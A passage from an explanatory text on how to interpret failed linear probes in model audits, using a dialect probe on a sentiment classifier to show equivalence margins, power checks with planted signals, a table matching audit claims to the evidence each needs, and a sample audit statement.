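| 100,000 | 51% | Yes | 51.3% | It reads a signal, but one below the margin |
| 1,000 | 55% | Yes | 57.6% | It reads a signal, perhaps above the margin |

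The first and third probes have the same accuracy, but only the third result is conclusive. If a probe performs at chance, the auditor needs about 620 posts for an 80% chance of showing that its accuracy is below 55%, and about 3,900 to show that it is below 52%. She should also set a lower margin, such as 48%, because a probe that is right only 40% of the time still reveals dialect: reversing its answers makes it right 60% of the time.

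The auditor has to fix the margin before seeing the data, since otherwise she could always choose one just above her upper limit. A margin for probe accuracy is hard to justify, because a company cannot easily say what harm a 52% accurate probe implies. Rewriting posts in the other dialect makes the choice easier. The company might decide to tolerate a changed label in at most 0.5% of posts. By the limits calculated earlier, the model would meet that margin if no label changed in 1,000 independent pairs, but not if five did.

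However many test posts she uses, an equivalence test on a probe's accuracy covers only that trained probe, not the rest of its family.

### From a failed probe to a claim about the model

Even a careful null result may support only a modest claim. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether language models represent the options they do not choose. The models read descriptions of small symbolic worlds, in matched pairs that differed in which unchosen option led onwards. A probe identified the right option 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (*p* = 0.18). Although the experiment had passed its positive controls, Sion does not conclude that such representations are absent, because in Sion's view a failed detection constrains only the instrument and population tested.

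The table lists the claims an auditor could make about dialect and the evidence she would need for each. The claims broadly become more ambitious, but a later claim does not always require the evidence for earlier ones. She needs no probe, for example, to test how often rewriting a post changes its label.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This probe failed to beat its baseline. | A score on held-out posts, a stated baseline and a false-alarm rate |
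| This probe's accuracy is below 53.6%. | A confidence limit from independent posts like those the claim covers |
| The audit would probably have found a signal of this kind and strength. | A power calculation, confirmed by planting such signals and repeating the whole audit |
| No probe in this family can extract more than a stated amount of information. | A bound for the whole family, enough posts to make it useful, and evidence that training came close to the best probe |
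| No classifier of any kind can identify dialect from this representation with more than a stated accuracy. | A representation built to allow such a proof, or an explicit assumption about how dialect could be stored |
| Changing the dialect changes the label in less than a stated share of posts. | Independent pairs of posts that differ only in dialect, and a confidence limit on the rate of change |
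| The model does not rely on dialect. | Proof that no change of dialect alters the output for any post in scope, which a sample of posts cannot provide |

Most audits with a single failed probe support the first two claims. The third takes extra work but little new theory, and readers learn much more from it about what the audit could have missed. Only the last two claims are about whether the model relies on the feature, so a company that wants to make either one should test the whole model instead of adding more probes.

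A useful audit statement names the attribute, the place in the model that the auditor examined, the probe family, the data, the detection limit and the scope of the conclusion. For the sentiment classifier it might read as follows, with invented figures for the planted signals:

The auditor tested whether a linear probe could distinguish African American English from Standard American English in the classifier's middle layer, using the 300-number vector at the last word of each post. The dialect labels came from a statistical model and contain some errors. She trained one probe on 20,000 posts and tested it on 1,000 others from the same source, balanced for dialect and sentiment. The probe was 51% accurate, against a baseline of 50%. With 95% confidence, its accuracy at predicting these labels on similar posts is below 53.6%. She also planted a linear dialect signal strong enough for an ideal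 linear probe to reach 55.5% accuracy, and the audit detected it in 166 of 200 runs. The audit could easily have missed weaker signals, and she did not test for nonlinear signals or examine other layers, other words, or posts from other sources. The failed detection does not show that the vector contains no information about dialect, or that the classifier's decisions do not depend on dialect.
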